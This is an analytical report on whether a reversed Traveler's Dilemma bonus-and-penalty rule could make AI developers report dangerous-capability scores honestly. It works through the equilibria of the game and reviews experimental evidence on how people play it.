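# The Traveler's Dilemma penalty as a way to get honest risk reports from AI developers

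## What is the Traveler's Dilemma, and how would its penalty apply to AI risk reports?

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number, and both receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named less also gets a small bonus, and the player who named more gets an equal penalty. Kaushik Basu introduced the game in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (1994), an article in the *American Economic Review*. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have mostly used it to argue about what rational people would do.

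In the story behind the game, someone who cannot check a fact tries to get it from two people who know it and would rather lie. Governments are in a similar position with the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, and a government that does not repeat the tests has to rely on what they report. Applying Basu's rule, a government would compare two developers' reports and penalize the more self-serving one, which looks like a cheap substitute for inspection. Whether this would produce honest reports depends on details of the game that are easy to miss in the story.

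### The game

Basu retold the story for general readers in 2007, in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. Lucy and Pete are flying home from a remote Pacific island with identical antiques, and the airline damages both. The manager is willing to pay but doesn't know what the antiques cost, and he expects both travelers to inflate the price if he asks. So he has each write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he treats the lower number as the true price and the traveler who wrote the higher one as a cheat. He pays the lower claimant the lower number plus $2, and the higher claimant the lower number minus $2. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Lucy receives $48 and Pete $44.

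The manager hopes the penalty will discourage the travelers from inflating their claims. A traveler who files alone can safely inflate the price, but when two travelers file, each risks being penalized for making the higher claim. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025), an experimental study that uses the game, describes it as reasonable for the manager to infer that the lower claimant is honest and the higher one is lying. But that inference can be wrong. If the antiques cost $30, claims of $46 and $100 are both inflated, yet Lucy still collects a reward for honesty for her $46 claim. This can happen because the manager does not know the true price, so the payment rule does not use it.

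Game theorists usually predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Two claims of 100 are not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by claiming a dollar less. Suppose Lucy expects Pete to claim some number *j* greater than 2. If she matches him, she gets *j*. If she undercuts him by a dollar, she gets *j* − 1 plus the bonus of 2, or *j* + 1. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains that undercutting by one dollar is her best possible reply.

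From 100, then, Lucy moves to 99 and expects $101. Pete can reason the same way, which would leave them with $99 each. Lucy could then get $100 by claiming 98. The same reasoning leads them down to 2, the lowest claim allowed. A traveler who moves up from there alone gets nothing instead of $2. Unequal claims aren't stable either, because the higher claimant could always do better by matching the lower claim. Two claims of 2 are therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the travelers get $2 each instead of the $100 each they would have received if both had claimed 100.

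The manager has stopped the travelers from inflating their claims, but he hasn't learned the price he wanted to know. If the antiques cost $60, he now pays $2 for them.

### Why Basu built it

Basu designed the game to make theoretical points, not to advise airlines. In his 2007 account, he says he wanted to contest the narrow view of rational behavior he found among economists and political scientists, challenge the libertarian belief that selfish choices make an economy efficient, and expose a paradox in the logic of rationality. Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013) quotes the 1994 article on that paradox: "All intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning in the traveler's dilemma."

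Each step of the formal reasoning is hard to fault. *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) lists its assumptions. Each player cares only about money and maximizes their own payoff, and their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under those assumptions, players rule out 100 first, because a claim of 99 never pays less than 100 and pays more if the other player writes 99 or 100. Once neither player would write 100, the same comparison rules out 99 in favor of 98, and so on down to 2. Yet most people who play the game choose numbers near 100, and they earn more by doing so.

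Basu blames the assumption of common knowledge. In a companion piece, Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he compares it to the assumption in early set theory that there is a set containing everything, which seemed natural until mathematicians traced several paradoxes to it. Adam Brandenburger, a game theorist at New York University, thought the behavior of real players contradicts only Nash equilibrium, not the rest of game theory. He pointed out in a letter, printed in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*, that rationality alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, which requires much stricter conditions. Either explanation should worry a regulator who wants to borrow the rule, because the effect of a $2 penalty depends on how far each player reasons about the other.

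Basu's examples of the game outside the laboratory are arms races and price cutting between firms. They do not include honest reporting. But Caffera, Dubra and Figueroa (2016), in *Mechanism Design when players' Preferences and information coincide*, treat the manager's problem literally, as an attempt to learn a number that both travelers know. Their work began as a paper on regulation, "Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth", about firms that know what it costs to cut pollution and want the regulator to think it costs more. They switched to the travelers at a colleague's suggestion. Their scheme adds occasional inspections to the comparison of claims.

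### What AI developers measure, and why they might report less

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that such a test should measure what the model adds to the tools a particular person already has. In one study it cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the multi-stage work. These results suggest different levels of danger, so a single dangerous-capability score from 0 to 100, though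 convenient for arithmetic, simplifies what developers have to report.

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by an industry body of leading developers, describes the usual arrangement, in which a company sets capability thresholds in advance, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds scrutiny or safeguards if it has. Many of these company policies also set conditions for halting deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models. A high score can therefore mean delay and extra cost for the company, which also designs and runs the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

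Rivalry adds to the temptation to report a low score. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leaders of American AI companies increasingly agreed that progress might soon require a slowdown, but no company could risk slowing down alone. A developer that reports a high score when its competitor reports a low one may be slowing down alone.

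Government restrictions can make the burden much heavier. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the restrictions ended on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The Anthropic case shows roughly what a developer could lose, but it is poor evidence that candor causes the loss. By Anthropic's account, a reported way around the model's safeguards prompted the order, and no score the company had published played a part.

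### Turning the rule around

The manager's rule discourages travelers from claiming too much, but developers usually gain by reporting too little danger, so a regulator who copied the rule unchanged would reward understatement. Suppose two models both deserve a risk score of 70, and one developer reports 70 while the other reports 40. The copied rule would accept 40 for both, give the bonus to the developer who understated the danger, and fine the one who told the truth. The regulator therefore has to trust the higher score instead.

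The reversed version below, the mirrored rule, is a new construction for the sake of analysis, and so are its numbers. Two developers report scores *r*₁ and *r*₂. The regulator acts on the accepted score *H* = max(*r*₁, *r*₂), which applies to both companies. Let each point of accepted score cost a developer one point of burden, meaning delay, safeguards or restrictions, so that a developer free of all burden would have 100 points and one facing the accepted score has 100 − *H*. The bonus and the matching penalty are both *B* points. A developer then ends up with:

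- 100 − *H* + *B* if it reported more danger than its rival
- 100 − *H* if the two reports match
- 100 − *H* − *B* if it reported less danger than its rival

Suppose again that both models deserve 70, with *B* = 2. If one developer reports 70 and the other 40, the accepted score is 70 and each company has 30 points before the adjustment. The truthful developer finishes with 32 and the other with 28. Understating the danger did not lower the accepted score, and the developer who did it lost 2 points. The rule is attractive because one honest report is enough to keep the accepted score at or above the truth.

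The mirrored rule is Basu's game under a change of labels. Treat 100 minus the reported danger as a developer's "claim" to be left alone. The higher danger score is then the lower claim, and the regulator accepts it just as the airline manager does. Reports of 54 and 0 correspond to claims of 46 and 100, and with *B* = 2 they pay 48 and 44, the same amounts that Lucy and Pete received. (The one difference is that claims can now go down to 0, where Basu's stop at 2.)

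| | Basu's travelers | Developers under the mirrored rule |
|---|---|---|
| What each reports | Price, from 2 to 100 | Danger, from 0 to 100 |
| The tempting lie | Too high | Too low |
| Number accepted for both | The lower | The higher |
| Who gets the bonus | The lower claimant | The higher reporter |
| Payoff before the adjustment | The lower claim | 100 − *H* |

Because the two games have the same structure, the incentive that lowers the travelers' claims to the minimum also raises danger scores toward the maximum.

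### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

No published proposal appears to apply Basu's rule to AI developers, in either direction. The nearest is an insurance scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). Developers would pay the government a fee based on the risk of disaster, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Trout recognizes that developers will want to understate the risk to lower their fees, and one of his remedies is to leave each developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee. The developers could all lower their fees by agreeing to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. This sets rivals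 against each other much as Basu's manager does. However, Trout wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, and nobody in his scheme pays a penalty for reporting less danger than a competitor.

Other work shares only part of the idea. *Coordinated Pausing* discusses a scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any one model fails. One bad result therefore binds everyone, as the accepted score does in the mirrored rule, but the auditor determines that result rather than the developers' own reports. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can design rules that drive out non-compliant AI providers and keep compliant ones in the market. Their model assumes that what happens to one provider does not depend on what the others do, though they mention that auctions make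 good use of such dependence.

### What the rule takes for granted

Basu assumes several things that a regulator would have to establish. The antiques are identical, so they have one true price, and if the claims differ, at least one is false. Two AI models rarely pose the same risk. If one is more dangerous, its developer can report truthfully and collect the bonus, while an equally truthful competitor gets a penalty and a burden that its model's risk doesn't justify.

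Both travelers also know the price, and each knows that the other knows it. Caffera and colleagues explicitly assume this in their own model, and also assume that the players agree about which outcomes are better. Developers know their AI models less well than a buyer knows what an antique cost. CSIS notes that an AI model's performance varies substantially with the prompts, the tools and the user's skill. A careful developer may therefore be unsure of its own model's score, let alone a rival's.

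The manager keeps the travelers apart until both have written their numbers. At least in the formal analysis, secrecy matters more than timing, because Pete faces the same choice if he writes second without seeing Lucy's number. AI companies, however, often publish their test results when they release a model, so a competitor that releases later can read them before reporting its own. The story also assumes a single authority that receives both claims and controls both payments. For AI, that authority would need the power to impose burdens on both companies and to lighten them for whichever one reported more danger, perhaps by shortening a review or cutting a fee, which voters may find hard to accept.

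Finally, the manager knows which way the travelers want to lie, but with developers the direction is only a good guess. A company might want investors or military customers to think its model is powerful, or it might accept a higher score because the same score would hurt a competitor more. The mirrored rule would give such a company a bonus for a lie it already wanted to tell.

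## Would two developers with equally dangerous models report the truth?

The mirrored rule is most likely to produce honest reports if Basu's assumptions about the travelers also hold for the developers. Suppose they do, two developers' models both have a true score of 40, and *B* is 2. If the developers reason as game theorists usually assume, both will report 100. This calculation for developers is original, but it follows published results about the travelers.

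### From 40 to 100

If both report 40, the accepted score is 40 and each developer gets 60 points. If one developer understated the danger, it would only incur the penalty and end up with 58.

A developer can, however, gain by overstating its risk. If it reports 41, the accepted score rises to 41, which leaves it 59 points, and the bonus brings it to 61. Its honest rival ends up with 57, because it loses one point to the higher accepted score and two to the penalty.

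The rival can anticipate this. If it expects a report of 41, it would get 57 points by reporting honestly, 59 by matching and 60 by reporting 42. The first developer can foresee that too and move to 43. At every step, the developer that goes one higher expects to gain a point, but once the other catches up, both are a point worse off. When both report 99, they get 1 point each, and either could get 2 by reporting 100. When both report 100, they get nothing, but neither can go higher, and a developer that reported less on its own would get −2. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (2022) calls the travelers' version of this reasoning the "stairway to hell".

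The developers reach 100 only by small steps. Against a rival that reports 40, the best reply is 41, and jumping straight to 100 would earn just 2 points. A report of 100 is best only if the other developer reports 99 or 100. Basu made the same point about the travelers in a 2007 article, where a claim of 2 is best only if the other traveler claims 2 or 3. The prediction therefore depends on a long chain of reasoning about what the other developer expects, and players in experiments often stop well before the end of it.

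### Why no other pair of reports is stable

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the travelers' only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the lowest amount allowed. In their version, claims run from $180 to $300, and the traveler who claims more pays the other $5. The same proof, with high and low swapped, works for the mirrored rule when scores are whole numbers and *B* is greater than 1.

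Two reports of 100 are an equilibrium, because a developer that reports less on its own leaves the accepted score at 100 and falls from 0 to −*B*. Any other pair of reports falls under one of two cases:

- The reports differ, and the higher one is *h*. The lower reporter has 100 − *h* − *B*. If it reported *h* instead, it would have 100 − *h*, a gain of *B*.
- The reports match at some number *r* below 100. Each developer has 100 − *r*. Either could report *r* + 1 and have 100 − (*r* + 1) + *B*, a gain of *B* − 1.

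In both cases at least one developer would do better by reporting a higher number, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

Letting the developers choose their reports at random doesn't create another equilibrium. Suppose each draws its report from a lottery, and compare the lowest numbers they might draw. If these numbers differ, the developer with the lower one would do better to replace it with the other's. If they are the same and below 100, either developer would do better to replace its lowest number with the next number up. *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad*, a forum post, uses a similar argument to show that both players get nothing in the only equilibrium of a game where two people can each name any amount up to £1 million and the one who names more pays the other 2p.

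This second argument starts from the lowest possible report, so the scale must have one. *A note on the equilibria of the unbounded traveler's dilemma* (Ispano, 2015) shows that if travelers can claim any amount, there are many more equilibria, in which they choose their claims at random and earn more. The equivalent for developers would be a danger scale with no lower limit, so a scale that stops at 0 rules out that case.

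Advice from the regulator would not help either. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, two claims of 2 are also the travelers' only correlated equilibrium. This means that if a mediator privately recommended a claim to each traveler, both would want to follow the advice only if it was to claim 2. If a regulator persuaded one developer that its rival would report the true 40, that developer would have a reason to report 41.

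### The true score makes no difference

With *B* = 2, the same thing happens to a nearly harmless pair of models and to a very dangerous pair.

| True score of both models | Points each if both are honest | Points for reporting one too many | Points for the honest rival | Equilibrium reports | Points each in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 96 | 92 | 100 and 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 61 | 57 | 100 and 100 | 0 |
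| 90 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 100 and 100 | 0 |

The temptation is one point in every row, because the regulator doesn't know the true score and can base the payoffs only on the reports. Umbhauer (2019) similarly observes in *Traveler's dilemma* that the equilibrium for lost luggage stays at the minimum claim whatever the luggage is worth, even if both travelers know its value. The mirrored rule stops developers from understating the danger, but a regulator that receives two reports of 100 can't tell whether the models deserve 5 or 90, so it learns no more than if it had assigned both models 100 without asking for reports.

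A reluctance to understate danger would not be enough to make the developers report the truth. Umbhauer considers travelers who dislike claiming more than their luggage is worth and finds that the equilibrium stays the same, since they can still gain by undercutting each other. A developer with the corresponding scruple would still feel free to overstate a danger. To stay at 40 when its rival reports honestly, it would also have to dislike overstating danger at least as much as it values the point it would gain.

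### What Basu's own rule would do

Without the reversal, the regulator would accept the lower danger score and reward the developer that reported it. If both true scores were 40 and both developers reported them honestly, each would again get 60 points. If one developer reported 0 instead, neither would carry any burden. The liar would get 102 points and the honest developer 98, so even the honest developer would be far better off than if both had told the truth.

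Reporting 0 is then a dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. If the rival reports anything above 0, a developer that reports 0 gets 102, and it could get no more than 101 with any other report. If the rival also reports 0, the developer gets 100, and it would get 98 with any other report. Reporting 0 is dominant for every positive *B*. Unlike under the mirrored rule, a developer wouldn't need to guess what its rival was thinking.

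Following their incentives leaves the travelers worse off, but it would give both developers what they want. If both reported 0, each would get 100 points, and the people their models later harmed would bear the consequences.

### How large the bonus has to be

The proof for the mirrored rule requires *B* to be greater than 1 because a developer that reports one point higher gains *B* but adds a point to its own burden. Above 1, the size of *B* doesn't change the equilibrium, although it greatly affects what people do in experiments.

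The size of the bonus, *B*, affects how much a developer can gain by lying. With *B* = 20 and an honest rival at 40, a developer gains by reporting anything from 41 to 59 instead of the true 40. The best of these reports is still 41, which gives the developer 79 and the rival 39. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* describes any two claims that differ by less than the bonus as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. A larger *B* therefore creates more such pairs. If the developers could choose only between 40 and 60, with *B* = 2, neither would abandon a shared report of 40, because moving to 60 alone would lower its payoff from 60 to 42.

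A regulator might conclude that it should keep *B* small. Suppose it sets *B* at 0.5. A developer that reports 41 beside an honest rival now gets 59.5 instead of 60, so the truth is stable. But so is every other pair of matching reports, because the lower reporter always loses 0.5 and going one point higher costs more than it earns. There are 101 equilibria, one for each score from 0 to 100. (At exactly *B* = 1 going higher makes no difference to the developer's total, so all of them survive.)

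Both developers score highest in the equilibrium where they deny all risk. If both report 0, each gets 100 points, compared with 60 if both report the truth. Neither could gain by breaking an agreement to report 0, so they wouldn't need to trust each other. They might still settle on 40 because it stands out as the true number, but the scoring gives them no reason to prefer it.

With a larger *B*, one developer could gain by betraying such an agreement, though perhaps only slightly. When *B* is 2, a developer that reports 1 while its rival reports 0 gains one point, and the rival loses three. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much of the players' combined payoff must be added to each player's own before the jointly best outcome becomes stable. For the Traveler's Dilemma this amount is (*B* − 1)/2, or half when *B* is 2. This is equivalent to each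 developer valuing a rival's point at a third of its own, which is conceivable if the same investors own large stakes in both. When *B* is 10, each would have to value a rival's point at about four fifths of its own. A larger bonus therefore makes collusion and shared honesty harder to sustain by exactly the same amount.

Whether a bonus is small also depends on the spacing of the scale. Umbhauer notes that if travelers consider only multiples of 10, a penalty of 5 is too small to make undercutting worthwhile, and every matching pair becomes an equilibrium. This is plausible, since roughly four fifths of the choices in her classroom games were multiples of 5. AI companies' policies usually have only a few capability thresholds. If a regulator used five levels, at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, *B* would have to exceed 25 before anyone gained by going one level higher. With a bonus of 2 and two developers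 whose models belonged at 50, both reporting 50 would be stable, but so would both reporting 0.

On a finer scale, a smaller bonus is enough. If developers reported in tenths of a point, any bonus above 0.1 would start the climb. If they could report any decimal, every positive *B* would do so, because a developer could always overstate by less than the bonus. Caffera and colleagues' proof for their own scheme similarly requires that a traveler can always claim slightly less than another traveler's lie. They point out that the proof would fail if there were gaps between the possible values.

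No bonus *B* makes the truth the only equilibrium. A bonus larger than one step leads both developers to report 100, and a smaller one makes the truth one of many equilibria. With no bonus, a developer can never lose by reporting 0, because a higher report may increase its burden but never reduces it.

### Is overstatement the safer mistake?

A regulator might accept all this and still like the rule, because people may die if a government underestimates a dangerous model, whereas a company loses time and money if it overestimates a safe one. Under the rule, the accepted score in equilibrium is never below the truth, which isn't guaranteed when developers can report whatever they like.

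If every model scores 100, the scores don't help a regulator decide what to do. A regulator with enough specialists to examine only one pair of models closely can't tell which pair to choose, and it can't direct safeguards to the models that need them. The unnecessary burden is also heaviest where the danger is least. Models that deserve 90 are each scored 10 points too high, while those that deserve 5 are each scored 95 too high. A developer that spent heavily to lower its model's true score from 90 to 5 would be no better off, since it would finish with 0 points either way.

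Banking offers a partial precedent. The United States government fines banks for failing to report transactions that look like money laundering, but not for reporting innocent ones. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens as the fines grow. Banks that are unsure about a transaction report it to be safe, and with high enough fines they report everything. Takáts observes that this is no more useful than reporting nothing, because the reports don't help the government decide which transactions to investigate.

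The American record fits this account. Over the preceding decade, and especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, fines rose and banks filed more reports, but money laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered held steady. Those trends could have had other causes. In 2022, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues still described excessive reporting as a crucial shortcoming that anti-money-laundering systems try to fix.

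The banks in this model are honest but uncertain, and they report too much because they fear missing something. The two developers, by contrast, know the score exactly and exaggerate it to beat each other, so better tests would not solve the problem. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks also pay for false alarms. The mirrored rule already discourages exaggeration in a similar way, because each extra point of danger a developer reports adds a point to its own burden. But with *B* = 2, the bonus for reporting more danger than the other developer is larger than that added burden.

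A regulator that began to discount inflated scores would make this worse. Suppose it grew used to reports of 100 and imposed only half a point of burden for each point of accepted score. Reporting one point higher would then add half as much burden as before, while the bonus stayed the same, so the gain from overstating would rise from 1 point to 1.5.

Accepting overstatement is easiest to justify when the regulator already has good reason to think every model is close to 100. Treating two models that deserve 90 as if they deserved 100 wastes only 10 points each. But a regulator that knew this much could impose the full burden directly, without asking for reports or paying bonuses.

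## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

The theory predicts that any bonus larger than one step of the scale will lead both players to choose the same extreme, which is the lowest claim for travelers and a danger score of 100 for developers. In experiments, people usually end up there when the bonus is large. When it is small, most go to the opposite end, which for developers would mean reporting almost no danger. The experiments used travelers' claims, which have to be converted into danger scores.

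### Claims depend on the size of the penalty

*Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), by Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt, reports the best-known experiment. Economics students at the University of Virginia made claims between 80 and 200 cents and kept what they earned, on top of $6 for taking part. They played ten rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The experimenters tried six sizes of bonus and penalty, from 5 to 80 cents. The equilibrium claim is 80 cents for all six.

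Basu's 2007 article gives the average claim as 180 cents with a 5-cent penalty and 120 cents with an 80-cent penalty, but the second figure describes only the first round. Holt's *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (2005) plots the averages round by round. With the 80-cent penalty, the students' average claim fell with practice from about 120 cents to nearly 80, the equilibrium, in the last four rounds. With penalties of 5 and 10 cents, average claims began at around 180 cents and rose slightly with practice, moving further from the equilibrium.

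In a conversion original to this report, a claim of 200 becomes a danger score of 0 and a claim of 80 becomes a danger score of 100. Each point is then worth 1.2 cents, so penalties in cents are divided by 1.2 to convert them to points.

| Penalty | Equivalent *B* | Average claims | Equivalent danger scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 cents | 4 or 8 | About 180, then slightly higher | About 17, then slightly lower |
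| 20 or 25 cents | 17 or 21 | Between 100 and 150 | Between 42 and 83 |
| 50 cents | 42 | Somewhat above 120, then close to 80 | Somewhat below 67, then close to 100 |
| 80 cents | 67 | About 120, then close to 80 | About 67, then close to 100 |

Nobody had told the students what the lost goods were worth, so their claims were neither true nor false. If developers behaved in the same way, their reports would depend on the size of the penalty and not on how dangerous their models were. A regulator that set *B* at 4 would receive reports of about 17, and one that set it at 67 would eventually receive reports near 100. The bonus of 2 points in the earlier examples is smaller than any that Capra and her colleagues tried.

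The penalty has the same effect on people who play only once. Goeree and Holt tested this in 2001 with claims from 180 to 300. According to *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013), about 80 percent of players claimed 290 or more when the penalty was small, with an average of 295. When the penalty was large, about 80 percent claimed exactly 180, the equilibrium. On the danger scale, a claim of 295 would be a score of about 4, and a claim of 180 would be a score of 100.

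In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca (2011) varied each player's bonus and penalty separately. Raising only a player's own bonus and penalty lowered that player's claims as much as raising both players' bonuses and penalties. Raising only the other player's bonus and penalty affected a player's claims when the player's own were low, but not when they were high. A regulator therefore couldn't count on a heavy penalty for one developer to change what its rival reports.

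### Why a small penalty has so little effect

Equilibrium reasoning assumes that each player knows what the other will do. Suppose instead that a developer under the mirrored rule thinks its rival is equally likely to report any whole number from 0 to 100. The developer is deciding whether to raise its own report from *r* to *r* + 1.

- If the rival reports less than *r*, the developer loses a point, because its own report sets the accepted score. This covers *r* of the 101 possible reports.
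- If the rival reports exactly *r*, the developer breaks a tie and gains *B* − 1.
- If the rival reports *r* + 1, the developer escapes the penalty by matching it and gains *B*.
- If the rival reports anything higher, nothing changes.

Raising the report helps the developer only while *r* is below 2*B* − 1, so the best report is about twice the bonus. With *B* = 2 the developer should report 3 or 4, and with *B* = 50 it should report 99 or 100. This calculation is also original to this report. It shows why the size of the penalty matters so much when a developer is uncertain about its rival.

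Capra and her colleagues tested an explanation called quantal response equilibrium, which replaces complete ignorance with a more realistic kind of uncertainty. Players sometimes make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their expected payoff. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(expected payoff / *μ*), where *μ* measures how error-prone the players are. If *μ* is close to zero, they nearly always choose the best option, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random. The players are in equilibrium when their expectations about each other's mistakes are correct.

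Holt's example has 13 possible claims, from 80 to 200 cents in steps of 10. The penalty and *μ* are both 10. Suppose a player is certain that the other will claim 80. Matching that claim pays 80 cents, and any higher claim pays 70. The weights are therefore exp(8), or about 2,980, for a claim of 80, and exp(7), or about 1,096, for each of the 12 higher claims. Dividing each weight by the total gives a probability of 18 percent for 80 and just under 7 percent for each of the others. A claim of 80 is still the most likely choice, but the average claim is 133.

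The other player should expect these mistakes too. Against someone whose claims are this scattered, a high claim earns more on average than it did against a certain 80, so the next average is 166. Repeating the calculation brings the average to 178, where it stays. In danger scores, a player who starts by expecting a report of 100 would report 56 on average, and the average would then fall to 28 and settle at 18. With a penalty of 50 cents, a higher claim against a certain 80 pays only 30 cents, so mistakes become rare and claims settle near 80.

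This model accounts well for the students' behavior, including the opposite effects of large and small penalties. But the experimenters estimated *μ* at 8.3 from the same data, and a model with an adjustable amount of error can fit many patterns. Basu was unimpressed by models that economists adjust until they reproduce the results, and thought such models offered less insight as they grew more complicated.

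Compte (2025, first circulated in 2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, answers part of this objection by deriving the amount of error from the game. In his model, players start by choosing at random and become more accurate as long as their behavior still settles down. Beyond a certain accuracy, they keep reacting to each other's latest choices and their behavior cycles, so he treats that level of accuracy as the limit of what they can learn. He finds that larger penalties lead to lower claims, and that the best claim is 80 when the penalty is above about 40 cents. The model's average claims are broadly consistent with the Virginia data for small penalties, but too high for large ones unless he adds small mistakes in how players carry out their choices.

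Compte also finds that when the penalty is small, the distance between players' claims and the highest allowed claim doesn't depend on the length of the scale. For developers, that distance is the reported danger, so a regulator could not raise low reports by extending the danger scale from 100 to 200. It would have to increase *B* instead.

### Limited reasoning, sympathy and learning

Another explanation is that people follow the undercutting argument for a few steps and stop. Between 2002 and 2004, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein asked people due to attend his lectures to play an online version without real payments. Players could claim from $180 to $300, and the penalty was $5. Of roughly 2,500 people from seven countries, 55 percent chose $300 and fewer than one in seven chose $180. Rubinstein suspected that $300 was an impulsive answer and that claims from $295 to $299 came from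 strategic reasoning. Response times fit his guess. People who chose $295 to $299 took 96 seconds on average, compared with about 70 for those who chose $300 or an amount from $181 to $294.

Even the people who seem to have reasoned about the game stopped within five dollars of the top. But reasoning a few steps down from the highest claim can't explain why the penalty matters so much, because the best reply to a claim of 200 cents is 199 whether the penalty is 5 cents or 80. The penalty does affect the best first reply if people start by imagining a rival who chooses at random, as in the calculation above. A chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), written with David Freeman, varies both the range of claims and the penalty to try to identify where people start. It finds that players differ in how much they reason.

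The starting point would also matter to a regulator. Developers who began with a report of 0 and reasoned for three steps would reach 3. If they began with the truth, they would overstate the danger by three points, which would be accurate enough for most purposes.

Basu suggests that altruism also plays a part, because many people don't want to let down a fellow traveler for an extra dollar. A player who undercuts makes the other pay the penalty, so an altruistic player should claim more when the other's penalty rises. But in the experiment that varied the penalties separately, Becchetti and colleagues found that raising the other player's penalty either lowered claims or had no effect. They attribute most of the changes between treatments to risk aversion. If altruism does keep students' claims high, it would probably have less influence on companies competing for the same customers, which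 might then report more danger than the student results suggest.

Players also learn from their results. In a classroom game that Holt describes, teams tended to raise their claim after making the lower one in a round and to lower it after making the higher one. With a 10-cent penalty, this did not lead them to the equilibrium, and they had little reason to move toward it. One team faced claims of 195, 117, 117 and 100 in its first four rounds. It would have earned 360 cents by claiming the equilibrium amount of 80 every time, and 489 cents by claiming 200.

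### What happens when players know the true value

In *Truth, Honesty, and Strategic Interactions* (2021), Bernabe, Hossain and Yu tested Basu's game with a true price for players to report. At Ryerson University in Toronto, 212 participants played six rounds, with claims from 20 to 100 and a penalty of 5. They saw no price in the first round. In each of the other five, they learned that both travelers had paid the same price, which was 25, 40, 60, 75 or 95, in random order. The equilibrium was 20 in every round. Participants did not learn the results between rounds.

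Fewer than 5 percent of all claims were for 20. Claims rose with the price, and the researchers classed 81 percent of participants as sensitive to it. The averages below follow from their regression estimates. The conversion to danger scores is this report's own. It treats a claim of 100 as no danger and a claim of 20 as a score of 100, which makes the penalty about 6 points.

| True price | Average claim | Equivalent true danger | Equivalent average report |
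|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 94 | 76 |
| 40 | 52 | 75 | 61 |
| 60 | 66 | 50 | 43 |
| 75 | 77 | 31 | 29 |
| 95 | 90 | 6 | 12 |

This is much better for a regulator than either the equilibrium or the results of the Virginia experiment. The average reports put the five levels of danger in the right order. But they are least accurate for the most dangerous models, where accuracy matters most, and would make those models look about 17 points safer than they are.

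The mirrored rule would correct some of this error because it accepts the higher of two reports. The travelers' bonus and penalty cancel out within each pair, so the average payoff equals the average claim the airline accepted. Over the five rounds with a price, the average accepted claim was about 55, while the average price was 59. In danger scores, the accepted average would be 56 and the true average 51, which is a small overstatement. However, an average over all five prices can hide errors in both directions.

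It is hard to know why people stayed close to the truth. About 31 percent of participants claimed the price or up to 5 more in at least four of the five rounds. They may have wanted to be honest, or simply used the price as a convenient number. To separate these motives, Bernabe and colleagues had another 213 people play a game that paid each traveler their own claim, plus a bonus for claiming more than the other. Claiming 100 was then best whatever the other player did. Without a price, 61 percent claimed 100, but at every price except 95 only 30 to 40 percent did. Many of those who claimed less than 100 evidently understood that 100 paid best, so a dislike of lying is the most natural explanation. *Dilemme du voyageur* (Lefebvre and Umbhauer, 2023) reports a French classroom experiment in which a commonly known luggage value became a focal point, a number that players settle on because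 it stands out.

Participants in Toronto gave up little money by being honest, because ten units of a claim were worth one Canadian dollar and the researchers paid for only one of the six rounds. Some participants may also have chosen the price because the game confused them. Only 31 percent of those who played Basu's version answered all three practice questions about the payoffs correctly before the researchers explained the rules again. A company facing months of delay would have much more to gain from a false report and would understand the rules better.

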